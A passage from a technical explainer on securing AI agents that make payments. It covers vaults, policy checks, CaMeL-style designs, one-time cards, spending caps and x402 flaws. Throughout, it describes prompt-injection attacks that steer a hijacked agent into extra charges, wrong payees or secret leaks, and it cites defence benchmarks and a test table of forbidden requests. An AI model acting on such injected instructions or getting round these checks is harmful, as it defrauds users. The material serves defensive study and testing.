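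**Many small losses may go unnoticed.** Of the four objections, this one exposes the biggest gap in the worked example, which counts a hijack as a single event. Mao and colleagues conclude that the most damaging campaigns are often cumulative, because each step looks plausible by itself. If a dishonest seller got the agent to add $20 to every order, the user would lose $9,600 in a year. That is more than the $8,000 she would lose if a thief emptied the standing card once, and she would be much less likely to notice it. A $60 limit wouldn't stop this, because the $38 ink order would still come to only $58.

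Setting each card's limit close to the expected price greatly reduces the possible loss. With $40 cards for $38 orders, the same seller could take at most $2 extra per order, or $960 a year. A monthly cap across all the cards would limit the total if the agent started placing extra orders. Separate cards also make the theft easier to find, since each should show exactly one charge that matches one order. But someone has to compare the charges with the orders, and this won't catch a seller who substitutes a cheaper cartridge at the same price.

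## Keeping the secret out of the model and checking each payment outside it

Issuing a card with a $40 limit for each order limits how much a hijacked agent can spend. But if the agent has to type the card number, copies still end up in the context, the logs and the other places listed earlier. A vault avoids this by storing the credential outside the agent's reach and adding it to payment requests itself. It works alongside a policy check, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each payment by fixed rules.

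### How a vault makes a payment

With a vault, buying the ink cartridge takes four steps:

1. The agent names a payment service and describes the payment: $38 to the ink shop from the "household card". The request contains no card number.
2. The policy check compares the request with its rules and refuses it if any rule fails.
3. The vault adds the card number to the approved request and sends it to the one address configured for that payment service.
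4. The payment service replies to the vault, which gives the agent only the result, such as "paid" and an order number.

The address in step 3 has to be fixed in advance. If the agent could choose it, a hostile review could make it choose the attacker's server, and the vault would send the card number there. The vault also has to filter the card number out of the reply in step 4, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

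*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a vault of this kind for healthcare agents. A separate program runs beside each agent, adds the right key to its requests and forwards them. It also limits the number, size and destination of the requests. Before the vault was introduced, an audit had found keys in start-up scripts, project folders and settings files that any user of the machine could read. An attacker who takes over one of these agents can still send requests through the vault, but can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere.

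*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) makes a similar case for payments. It argues that if an agent can reach a private key, a single injection or model error can cause an unauthorised transfer. Its proposed design therefore separates the agent's reasoning from the part that moves money. The paper supports the proposal with threat modelling.

### Paying on an ordinary checkout page

A vault like this needs a payment service that accepts requests from software. In Forter's data, most agent orders instead went through shops' ordinary pages, where the card number has to be entered in a form. There are ways to enter it without passing it through the agent's context, but each leaves something exposed.

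A hosted checkout page is a payment form that the payment processor runs, so the shop never receives the card number. However, an agent still needs the card number if it fills in the form. The agent can instead prepare the basket and send the user a link, so that she pays on her own phone. She also sees the total before paying, but the agent can't finish the order without her.

A password manager can fill in a form while the agent isn't reading the page. With 1Password's tool for Claude, the agent requests a login and the user approves the request in 1Password's own app. 1Password then fills in the page, but only if the site matches one saved with that login. The agent stops reading the page until 1Password has submitted the form. If that fails, 1Password clears the fields before the agent starts reading again. Approval lasts for one agent session, up to nine hours.

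According to Anthropic's help page, this tool handles logins and one-time codes but not card numbers. The agent could still make a payment by signing in to a shop where the user has saved a card. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts, noting that once the agent has signed in, only the agent product's own safeguards govern what it does there.

The user can also take over the browser and type the secret herself. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, she enters her username and password in a special form that sends them directly to the remote browser. According to OpenAI, a second model first checks the request for phishing, and the main model never sees what she types. But the login stays active for later tasks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the login cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or a second factor,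 and that this browser keeps running after the user turns off her computer. ChatGPT still asks her to confirm each payment.

Having the user take over the browser to enter a card number protects it less if the agent can see the page afterwards. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the user and ChatGPT can see the same page, so ChatGPT may be able to read a card number left in a form. An agent that reads the page's code can sometimes find the number even if the field looks blank or masked.

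| Method | What screenshots and page text can still show | What the agent can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vault | Little, if the vault filters the reply | Request any payment the policy check allows |
| Hosted checkout page, with the user paying | The order, and often her name, address and the card's last four digits | Fill the basket with the wrong goods |
| Password manager | The username and everything in the account after login | Use a card saved in that account |
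| User takes over the browser | Anything left on the page when she hands control back | Use whatever she signed in to |

### Two experiments on a vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. The vault gives the agent's code a list of connectors, each linking a stored secret to the address of one outside service. The code names a connector, and the vault adds the secret to requests for that address.

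Kenney and colleagues ran 16 probes in seven areas and decided beforehand what result each should produce. The code had access to a connector for FRED, an economic data service, in one experiment and to a connector for GitHub in the other. It found no secrets in its own settings, in 12 files where programs often keep them, or in a request it had prepared for GitHub. It then contacted three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and none had received a secret. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of a key, even when the code had access to the GitHub connector.

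The GitHub connector worked, because GitHub accepted the request even though the code supplied no key. Without that success, the clean results could have meant that the code had no network access.

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector did not work. FRED rejected the request because the vault put the key in a request header instead of the web address. The mistake leaked nothing, but a similar one in a payment system could stop a bill from being paid on time.

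The results are good evidence that this vault kept two secrets out of the places Kenney and colleagues searched. But sixteen hand-picked probes on the company's own product cannot establish a failure rate. Neither connector led to a payment service, and the tests did not cover redirects, browser tools or a permitted site that an attacker had taken over.

The expert ratings mentioned earlier cover a wider range of threats. Each rating is likelihood times impact, both scored from 1 to 5. A vault lowers the rating for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, and the rating for prompt injection from 25 to 12. Injection still rates fairly high because a vault does little to stop injected instructions from steering the agent.

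A vault lowers the risk rating for an over-privileged connector only from 20 to 15, because it hides the key without reducing what the key permits. Reducing the risk further requires a narrower credential or a check on each payment. The ratings are judgements, and Kenney and colleagues say the most useful next step would be to run an established injection benchmark against a vault.

### Writing a policy check

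A rule for buying the ink might read:

```
Allow a payment only if:
  payee        is the ink shop's merchant account
  amount       is at most 40.00
  currency     is US dollars
  daily total  is at most 60.00, including this payment
  purpose      matches an unpaid order for the chosen cartridge
Otherwise, refuse it.
```

The amount has to be the final total from the shop, because an agent's report can be wrong, as it was when Operator bought the eggs. The currency matters because 40 Kuwaiti dinars are worth about $130. The daily total has to include payments still in progress. Otherwise, two $38 requests that arrive together can both pass, even if their sum exceeds the daily limit.

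Purpose is the hardest condition to enforce. If the agent fills in a "purpose" field, a hijacked agent can write "printer ink" beside a gift card. The check must compare the product the user chose with information the model didn't write, such as the product number in the shop's basket. Without that comparison, a $38 gift card from the ink shop would be approved, because it meets every other condition in the rule. The issuer can also enforce some of the other limits, as the next section explains.

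The payee condition is also separate from the vault's fixed address, because a request to Stripe's API goes to Stripe whichever account receives the money. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, state the general point as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". In their tests, an agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and injected text told it to include a secret. Blocking all network access stopped the attacks but also cut completed ordinary runs to 6 of 8 in one set and 12 of 24 in another. When a separate program sent requests to approved addresses, the reports got through again, along with the secrets.

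Singh and Srinivasa then tried checking the contents. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file missed two attacks that sent only the secret value. In a follow-up, a stricter rule that accepted only an exact approved text blocked both attacks, but it also rejected two texts with harmless formatting differences. Converting the text to a standard form before comparing it solved that problem. These were small studies with one model, but the same approach suits payments. A program can convert "$38" and "38.00 USD" to the same amount and then compare it exactly.

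The payment can also change after the check. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, prevent this by tying each approval to one exact request:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an invoice to an approver.
2. A trusted program adds the user's identity and the session, and writes every detail in a fixed form.
3. It computes a short code from those details with a secret key. The policy engine approves that code.
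4. Another trusted program recomputes the code just before acting. If anything has changed, or someone has already used the approval, it refuses.

If a malicious tool replaces the recipient between the check and the payment, the code no longer matches. SecureClaw also gives the agent reference numbers instead of sensitive data, along with short summaries, such as an invoice's supplier, amount and due date. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.64%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action the policy allows is what the user wanted, and a vague policy can still approve the wrong payee.

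### Rules that follow the task

A fixed rule works well for ink, but writing one for every new task would be tedious. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive, for example "pay, if the payee is the ink shop and the amount is at most $40". Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call they do not allow.

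The model can propose new rules if the agent learns something during the task that requires them. Suppose a deceptive review leads the model to propose a limit of $88. A solver, a program that reasons exactly about logical conditions, compares the old and new rules and finds that the new ones would allow an $88 payment that the old ones would not, so the change needs approval. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, 6% of changes needed approval, few enough that a user might read them.

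With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks on agents, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues got these results while automatically approving every change, to represent a careless user. When a human reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Singh and Srinivasa report that the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%.

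Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as a listing that persuades the agent to choose the attacker's product. It also works only on text, so it can't check a click on a picture of a checkout page.

Much of the benefit may come from a simpler measure, limiting the agent to the tools its task needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed an existing defence in which a model only chooses those tools before the agent starts. On 76 AgentDojo tasks, the defence reduced attack success from 45.7% to 6.5%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. It would remove the payment tool while the agent summarises email, but it wouldn't help at the ink shop, where the agent needs that tool.

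### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further. It prevents outside text from reaching the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads web pages and emails and extracts specific values from them, such as a price.
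3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the values the call would use.

A hostile review can make the quarantined model return the wrong price, but it can't add a gift card purchase to the plan. The labels protect the values themselves. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source:

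send_money → not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

This rule would stop the forged invoice described earlier, but it would also stop a genuine one, because its account number and amount come from outside too. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension of it, which checks the whole plan before execution, on AgentDojo's tasks without any attacks. Both systems blocked 6 of the 16 banking tasks.

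For many payments, a sensible compromise is to be strict about the payee and looser about the amount. For example, the user can save the electricity company's account number once as trusted, and the policy can allow the amount on the bill up to a cap. The agent can then pay a bill that varies from month to month, but a forged invoice with a new account number needs the user's approval.

### What these designs cost in completed tasks

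CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original evaluation, against 84% for an agent without it, according to Singh and Srinivasa. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, found a much higher cost when they compared several defences in the same test software with GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
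| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The comparison isn't neutral, because Hempel and colleagues built Kairos, and they ran each configuration only once. CaMeL nevertheless had the lowest attack success in their test, and other work helps explain why it finished so few tasks. The privileged model has to write a working program before it sees any results, so it needs to know what format each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add this information to the tool descriptions, as CaMeL's own evaluation had. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped an attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the program made at most two tool calls, usually fetching information and then stopping.

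The defence can do more harm than good. In the earlier example of 480 sessions a year, completing 38.0% of tasks instead of 82.7% would leave about 215 more tasks unfinished. Without the defence, a hijack rate of 0.1% would mean about one hijack every two years. The defence is not worth using for an agent with a $60 card, but it could be for one that sends large bank transfers. Benchmark tasks differ from real ones, so a buyer should measure the completion and hijack rates on her own payments.

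Kairos is one of several 2026 designs that try to recover the lost tasks. It monitors everything the agent sends out, including requests from scripts the agent has written. The policy allows a request if all its values come from trusted sources. Otherwise, a second model compares the request with the user's task. When Hempel and colleagues switched off the second model and refused every uncertain request, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and attack success hardly changed.

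Kairos can let an agent continue working on a copy of a file while a decision is pending. A payment is usually harder to postpone because the agent's next step depends on whether it went through, so the second model has to decide before the request is sent. That model reads untrusted text, which can mislead it. When an attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an agent with no defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and "pay this invoice" is that kind of task. A fixed limit on amounts and payees is still useful because the second model can't override it.

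Open-ended tasks are harder for all these designs. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent works out what to do as it goes, an undefended agent completed 53.3% of ordinary tasks, Kairos 51.7% and Progent 6.7%. The figures for Progent and the undefended agent come from AgentDyn's creators. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of the comparison because it fixes its plan at the start. Searching for the cheapest hotel is also open-ended, because the agent doesn't know whom it will pay until it has finished looking.

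Payments are harder to check when an agent works from screenshots, because a policy can check "pay $38 to the ink shop" but not "click here". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add new steps to the plan but could still mislead the agent about which branch to follow. In one attack, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice sent the agent to a malicious site. If that site were a fake shop, the agent might follow the plan to a checkout page, so the payee still needs to be checked outside the browser.

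### Testing the setup

The earlier test with a dummy card number also works for a vault if the number goes into the vault instead of the chat. The trial purchase should succeed, because otherwise later refusals may only mean that the connection is broken. Once the copy sites have been searched, the test is worth repeating with a declined card and a timeout, because leaks often occur in error reports.

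A plain text search can miss copies of the card number. Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed three leaks in which the secret was in a different form. The search should cover the number with and without spaces and in common encodings, and someone should look through the screenshots. Using a different dummy number for each run shows which run produced a leak. A receipt will normally show the last four digits, but the test has failed if the full number appears anywhere outside the vault and the payment service.

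Next, the tester should send prohibited requests directly to the policy check and the vault, as a hijacked agent could, without waiting for the model to make a mistake.

| Request | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| The vault's card, sent to a server the tester controls | Refused; the server receives no card number |
| $38 to a different shop | Refused |
| $40.01 to the ink shop | Refused |
| 38 Kuwaiti dinars to the ink shop | Refused |
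| Two different $38 orders at the same moment | At most one goes through |
| A $38 gift card from the ink shop | Refused |
| An approved payment with the payee changed | Refused |
| An approved payment sent a second time | No second charge |
| Any payment while the policy check is offline | Refused |
| An order from a shop where the browser is logged in | Refused, or impossible without the user |

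Most of these tests need only a few runs, because ordinary code should give the same answer to the same request. The test that places two orders at the same moment is worth repeating many times, because its result can depend on timing.

The tester should confirm each refusal in the payment service's records and on the test server, because the agent may report a payment incorrectly and the policy check's log covers only the requests that reached the check. Singh and Srinivasa likewise judged their tests by what the receiving server got. Anyone who later gives the agent a new tool should run the tests again, because the tool may let the agent pay without going through the check.

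## Issuing a credential for one purchase

A policy check can refuse an $88 order only if the request passes through it. When an agent types a card number into a shop's form, the shop sends the charge to the card issuer, which makes the final decision to approve or decline it. A card created for one purchase lets the issuer enforce some of the limits.

### One card from request to refund

Link is Stripe's wallet for consumers. Since April 2026 it has also had a version for agents, which Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* introduced. It issues one-time cards backed by a card or bank account that the user has already saved. Going by the developer guide, Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, and the help page from Link, the ink purchase would run as follows:

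1. **Request.** The agent asks to spend up to $40. It has to name the ink shop, give its web address and explain the purchase in at least 100 characters.
2. **Approval.** The user sees the request on Link's website or in its app and has 30 minutes to approve it with a passkey, her face or her fingerprint. If she doesn't respond, the request expires.
3. **Creation.** Link places a $40 hold on her own card and creates a new card number for the agent.
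4. **Retrieval.** The agent collects the number and enters it in the shop's form.
5. **Authorisation.** The shop requests $38, and the issuer approves it.
6. **Closure.** The one-time card stops accepting purchases.
7. **Capture.** The shop has up to seven days to collect the $38.
8. **Refund.** If she returns the cartridge, the shop may refund the one-time card, and Link then passes the money back to her own.

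The agent never has the user's real card number, but it may see the temporary one. Stripe advises companies that host agents to write the card details to a file, so that the model receives only the brand, the last four digits and the expiry date. Otherwise, the full number and security code can end up in the model's context and the logs. A file is less secure than a vault, because an agent that runs code may be able to open it.

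A thief who copies the temporary card number has to use it before the agent does and before the card stops working. In Stripe's sample output, that happens 12 hours after the agent's request, although the printed expiry date is in 2029.

If shipping brings the total to $44, the agent can ask for a higher amount as long as it hasn't used the card. The user has to approve the new total. If Link can't raise the limit, the agent can still use the card with its $40 limit. The agent can cancel a request it no longer needs. If the user disconnects the agent from Link, its pending requests and unused cards expire.

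The approval step depends on the agent's explanation of the purchase, which may be false if the agent is hijacked. Link also tells users that they are approving only a proposed amount. The card's limit is useful because it applies even if the explanation is false.

### Why an agent can't argue with the issuer

Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes the order in which Stripe checks a charge on a card that a company has issued through it. Stripe first confirms that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the card's spending controls allow the charge. If the company has set up its own check, Stripe then sends the company the details of the charge and waits two seconds for an answer.

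The shop's request reaches Stripe through the card network and includes none of the conversation between the agent and the user. A hijacked agent can write that the purchase is urgent or that the user has agreed to pay more, but the software comparing $88 with $40 never receives the message. To get around the limit, the agent would need a tool that changes it or creates another card, or a person it could persuade to do so.

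The company's own check can apply rules that are too specific for the standard controls. When the company creates a card, it can attach notes such as an order number and the permitted supplier, and Stripe returns these with each request. An ordinary program can then compare the permitted supplier with the merchant requesting payment. It shouldn't rely on a language model, which an attacker could mislead. The company should also set Stripe to decline a charge if the check doesn't return a result within two seconds, since Stripe may otherwise approve it unchecked.

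With Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a company can have a card close after a chosen number of payments. For purchases above $1, Stripe counts approved authorisations, so a single-use card closes as soon as Stripe approves the first purchase, usually before the shop has captured any money. Shops often test a card with a charge of $1 or less that they never collect, and Stripe allows one such test without closing the card.

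Declined charges don't count either. If a hijacked agent tries to spend $88 on a card with a $40 limit, Stripe declines the charge, but the card stays open and the agent can then try to buy a $38 gift card. A company can make this harder by having its own software cancel the card after the first decline, but this also stops some legitimate purchases.

Closing the card doesn't block every later charge. A capture always succeeds if the issuer has already approved the authorisation. A shop can also submit a force post, which is a charge without authorisation, and network rules require Stripe to process it even on a closed card. In Stripe's example, a card closes after a $15 purchase and a $5 force post still goes through. The company may then have to dispute the $5 charge. These cases need a merchant that breaks the rules or makes a mistake, so they matter more when buying from a dishonest shop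 than when a card number is stolen.

### The products available in late 2026

Stripe also offers shared payment tokens, which work at sellers whose systems accept them. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes how the agent's software creates a token for one seller and sets its currency, maximum amount and expiry time. The seller charges the token without seeing the card number, and the agent's operator can revoke the token at any time. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 limit and lasts 24 hours.

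Visa and Mastercard have their own tokens for agents, which stand in for a card the customer already has. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes Stripe's Viraj Gupta, who wrote that these tokens are "scoped to the customer's intent" and that an agent can store a token once and use it at many sellers. Visa's safeguards for payments inside ChatGPT include spending limits and approvals, according to Fortune (2026).

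Several financial technology firms offer cards that companies can give to agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) likens Mercury's version to a new employee's corporate card. The company sets the budget, merchants and spending categories, and the agent buys within those limits without approval for each transaction. Ramp issues virtual cards that outside agents can use within a company's policy. Corpay lets approved agents create cards themselves, and a card can be limited to a specific transaction or purpose (Bacudo, 2026, *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*).

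| Credential | What the agent sees | What is restricted | How long it lasts | How to end it early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe one-time card | A temporary card number, unless software keeps it in a file | One payment, up to the approved total, for a named seller | Until the purchase; 12 hours in Stripe's sample | Cancel the request or disconnect the agent |
| Stripe shared payment token | A token | One seller, currency and maximum amount | Until the money or time runs out; 24 hours in the sample | Revoke the token |
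| Visa or Mastercard agent token | A token | Purchases that fit the customer's intent | Reusable at many sellers | Deactivate the token, without replacing the card |
| Mercury agent card | A card number of its own | Budget, merchants and categories | Many purchases | Freeze or cancel the card |
| Ramp card for agents | A virtual card | The company's spending policy | Depends on the company's settings | Cancel the card |
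| Corpay Agent Card | A virtual card the agent creates | Limits set for a transaction or purpose | One transaction, if the company issues cards that way | Cancel the card |

Only the two Stripe credentials at the top are clearly ephemeral. Visa's and Mastercard's agent tokens and Mercury's cards are limited but not ephemeral, because they are designed for repeated purchases. Ramp's and Corpay's cards could be either. A buyer should ask both firms whether a card closes automatically after one purchase, since a "scoped" card may work for one order or for a whole year. Buyers may also want to ask Corpay what caps total spending across all the cards an agent creates.

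A standing card with a tight budget may still be sensible. If an agent buys $20 of office supplies every few days, approving each purchase would take more effort than the risk justifies.

The same product can give an agent different kinds of credentials at different businesses. According to Stripe, Meta's Muse agent pays with the payment method the user has saved in Link at more than a million businesses that accept Link, and with a single-use card elsewhere. The user approves the total in both cases. Stripe also lets companies combine the two types by having Visa or Mastercard create an agent token from a card issued through Stripe.

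### Setting limits for a grocery order

The ink has one price and arrives in one parcel. Groceries are harder. Suppose an agent fills a basket with an estimated total of $84. The grocer will deliver fresh food on Monday and household goods on Tuesday, and it may replace items that are out of stock. The user allows a 15% margin:

$84 × 1.15 = $96.60

She issues a card that works only at this grocer, expires after 48 hours, and has a total spending limit of $96.60. The grocer then makes two substitutions, which raise Monday's delivery from $56 to $61 and Tuesday's from $28 to $30.50, for a final bill of $91.50.

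A stricter card might allow exactly $84 and one capture. Issuers can't normally refuse a capture they have already authorised, so in practice such a card closes after the first approved charge. If the grocer charges each delivery when it packs the order, the two cards behave very differently:

| Event | $84, one capture | $96.60, several charges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday's delivery, $61 | Approved, and the card closes | Approved; $35.60 left |
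| Tuesday's delivery, $30.50 | Declined | Approved; $5.10 left |

The user gets her vegetables but no washing powder, although $23 of the limit was unused. The agent may then make things worse by ordering everything again with a new card.

Some grocers instead reserve the whole estimate at checkout. The issuer approves the $84 and closes the strict card. When the substitutions add $7.50 to the bill, the issuer declines the extra charge because the card is closed. The grocer has to remove an item, absorb the difference or ask for another card. If the grocer tries to reserve a little more than $84 at checkout to allow for substitutions, the issuer declines the strict card before the order is packed.

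The 15% margin isn't enough if the grocer reserves $84 at checkout and then makes a new $61 request on Monday before releasing the first hold, because the two add up to $145. The issuer declines the second request, since Stripe counts both captured charges and outstanding authorisations toward a limit. The grocer can avoid this by capturing from the original hold or by reversing it first, which frees the money at once. Raising the limit to $145 would also work, but a hijacked agent could then spend that much.

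The limit must apply to the card's total spending. If the card allowed three charges of up to $96.60 each, the maximum loss would be $289.80. It also makes sense to base the margin on past orders, since a grocer whose bills rarely rise by more than 5% doesn't need a 15% margin.

The 48-hour limit applies to new authorisations. If Tuesday's delivery slips to Thursday, the issuer will decline the charge, and the user will have to approve another card. The grocer can still collect money it reserved within the 48 hours. Most merchants have seven days to collect, so a charge that appears on Friday may be legitimate.

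Link's one-time card fits this order badly because it can't be used twice. The user could approve one card per delivery if the grocer accepts separate payments. A company issuing its own cards through Stripe can set the card to close after two payments. A shared payment token with a $96.60 maximum and a 48-hour expiry looks like the best match, though the grocer would have to accept such tokens. Stripe tracks the total captured and closes the token when that total reaches the maximum, which suggests that a seller can charge the token in parts.

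None of these limits replaces the basket check, since an $80 gift card would fit comfortably within $96.60.

### Purchases that don't end at checkout

Hotels often reserve more than the price of the room. If two nights cost $400 and the hotel adds a $100 deposit, a card limited to $400 is declined, even though the guest may never owe more than that. The hotel may later request additional authorisations for room service or cleaning. Under Visa's separate rules for these estimated and incremental charges, a merchant can increase its estimate more than once but must release the excess if the final bill is lower (Visa, 2024).

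A single-use card closes after the first hold, so it would decline a later room service charge. Hotels can also capture money up to 31 days after authorisation. The simplest solution is for the agent to book a prepaid room with a one-time card and the guest to present her own card at the desk for the deposit. If the agent has to pay for the whole stay, the card's limit must cover the deposit and the card must stay open until checkout. Limiting the card's lifetime then gives little protection, so a firm spending limit and a restriction to that hotel matter more.

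A single-use card closes after its first charge, so it can't pay for renewals if a shop slipped an unwanted subscription into the order. However, many services start a free trial by checking the card without charging it, which leaves a single-use card open. Unless the card has a time limit, it can still pay when the trial turns into a paid plan a month later.

Letting the card expire may not end a subscription already charged to it. Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards, and a company has to cancel the card or deactivate its holder to block them. Blocking the payment doesn't cancel the contract with the seller, so the user could still owe the money.

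Tips added at capture can take a charge over the card's limit. Having the agent enter the tip when it orders is safer, because the user then approves it as part of the total. Afterwards, ordinary software can compare the amount authorised with the amount collected and flag any difference.

**Late refunds** can go to a card that no longer works, because a merchant can send a refund only to the original payment method, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. The refund questions in Stripe's *Issuing* explain that a deactivated card can still receive a refund, and a cancelled card can in certain scenarios. The issuer often sends the money on to a bank account or replacement card. Stripe warns that it sometimes links a refund to the wrong purchase or to none.

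A refund to a standing card appears on the same statement as the purchase, but with 40 one-time cards a month, someone has to know which one was used to buy the cartridge. The user's software should keep the card's last four digits with the order. Link also advises users to keep the merchant's refund confirmation, including the date, amount and reference number.

Merchant locks are weaker on marketplaces. *Card controls*, the Checkout.com guide mentioned earlier, describes restricting a card to particular merchant identifiers. Many marketplaces take the payment themselves and pay the sellers later, so thousands of sellers share the marketplace's identifier. A card locked to the marketplace could therefore be used to buy from the attacker's listing instead of the one the user chose. The same is true of a delivery service that collects money for many grocers.

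A shared payment token can be narrower, because its creator can add an identifier for a particular seller on a platform or for a particular cart. The identifier helps only if the marketplace supports it and charges the token for that seller alone. Otherwise, the policy check has to read the seller's name from the basket before the agent pays.

### What merchants pay for one-time cards

Merchants complain that Stripe's one-time cards are classed as commercial and cost more to accept, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report. Part of what a merchant pays on a card sale goes to the issuer, and that part is generally higher for business cards than for consumer cards. Even when a shopper funds the purchase with a personal card, the merchant receives a different card number, issued through Stripe.

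The difference could matter to a grocer. If the card cost one percentage point more, a hypothetical figure, the grocer would pay another 92 cents on the $91.50 order. Grocers often keep only a few cents of profit per dollar of sales, so this could be a large part of their profit on the order. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, an earlier way to buy inside ChatGPT, charged merchants 4% of each sale, or $1.52 on a $38 cartridge. Fortune reports that merchants considered this too expensive.

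Higher costs give shops a reason to refuse one-time cards or to block agents that use them. The user might then give the agent her ordinary card, which is cheaper for the shop but much riskier for her. Banks can discourage this, as JPMorgan has done by blocking agents that pay with its customers' card numbers.

Mastercard wants agents to use tokenised versions of the cards that customers choose, which would preserve their rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Such a token would presumably also keep the card's consumer status and its lower cost to the shop. Mastercard has a commercial interest in keeping its cards central to these purchases, but the proposal does address the merchants' complaint. A token need not be reusable, and a consumer token that closed after one purchase would protect the user as a one-time card does, without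 making the sale more expensive for the shop.

### Spending caps and temporary keys for crypto wallets

A crypto wallet has no issuer to refuse a payment, so the limits have to be in the software that controls the money. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to set them.

The simpler one is a token allowance. The owner authorises another address, such as the agent's, to spend up to a set amount of one cryptocurrency, and the program that tracks that currency blocks anything above it. A standard allowance doesn't limit who receives the money, and it normally lasts until it is spent or the owner revokes it. An agent with a $40 allowance can therefore lose $40 to anyone, even months after the intended purchase.

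The other way is a programmable account, a wallet that is a small program on the blockchain. It checks each transaction against the owner's rules before the money moves. The rules can cover the total spent over time, the number of payments and the purpose for which the owner delegated access.

A programmable account can also accept temporary keys, which are the closest equivalent to a one-time card. The owner keeps the main key away from the agent and registers a second key that can, for example, pay only one recipient, up to $40, within 24 hours. The agent signs payments with this second key. A thief who copies it faces the same limits, and the owner can remove it from the wallet before it expires, whereas nobody can cancel an ordinary wallet key.

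The wallet's program enforces limits in place of the issuer, but it offers no refunds or dispute process. An error in the program can also expose the whole balance, so it is wise to keep only a small amount in any wallet an agent can use.

### x402 payments

Agents may need to make many tiny payments, for example a cent for each weather report. Zhang and colleagues argue that card systems such as Mastercard Agent Pay suit this poorly because each payment needs its own authorisation. Coinbase introduced x402 for such cases in May 2025. It uses a long-dormant web response code, 402, which means "Payment Required". A purchase takes five steps:

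1. The agent requests a paid page or service.
2. The seller's server replies with the price, the currency, the recipient and a number that may be used only once.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment with those details, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for the seller, checks the signature and the buyer's balance.
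5. The seller delivers the page or service before, or while, the facilitator completes the payment on the blockchain.

The signature is an ephemeral credential. It specifies one recipient and one amount, expires, and should work only once. Someone who copies it can't redirect the money. But the wallet key that produces the signatures is a standing credential, and a hijacked agent can use it to sign a payment to another seller. Spending caps and temporary keys are therefore still necessary with x402.

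The system had processed about 130 million transactions by May 2026, though monthly volume had fallen since late 2025. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published that month, analyzes the security of the protocol, its official software and live deployments. It reports four kinds of flaw and a fifth problem that no pricing rule of a certain type can solve.

| Problem | What a dishonest buyer can do | Where it arises |
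| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-resource substitution | Pay for one item and collect another at the same price | The protocol |
| Duplicate-settlement race | Get several deliveries for one payment by sending requests at the same moment | The software kits |
| Allowance overdraft | Use more of a metered service than the authorised payment covers | The protocol's "up to" scheme |
| Denial of settlement | Receive a service whose payment never completes | The seller's setup |
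| Hidden-compute pricing | Make an AI service do expensive work that its price doesn't reflect | The seller's setup |

The first flaw arises because the signature covers the seller and the amount but not the item. The seller's software is supposed to check the item separately, but Ling and colleagues found mistakes in several official kits. The Python and TypeScript versions omitted the check. The Java version compared the request with a field that the buyer hadn't signed and could therefore change. The Go version relied on the facilitator, which checks only the payment.

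In the worst cases, attackers could get everything they requested without paying properly. Other companies independently confirmed the duplicate-settlement problem. The tests covered official software and a live service from the company Thirdweb, so the flaws are more than theoretical. Ling and colleagues disclosed the flaws to the vendors and proposed fixes for each.

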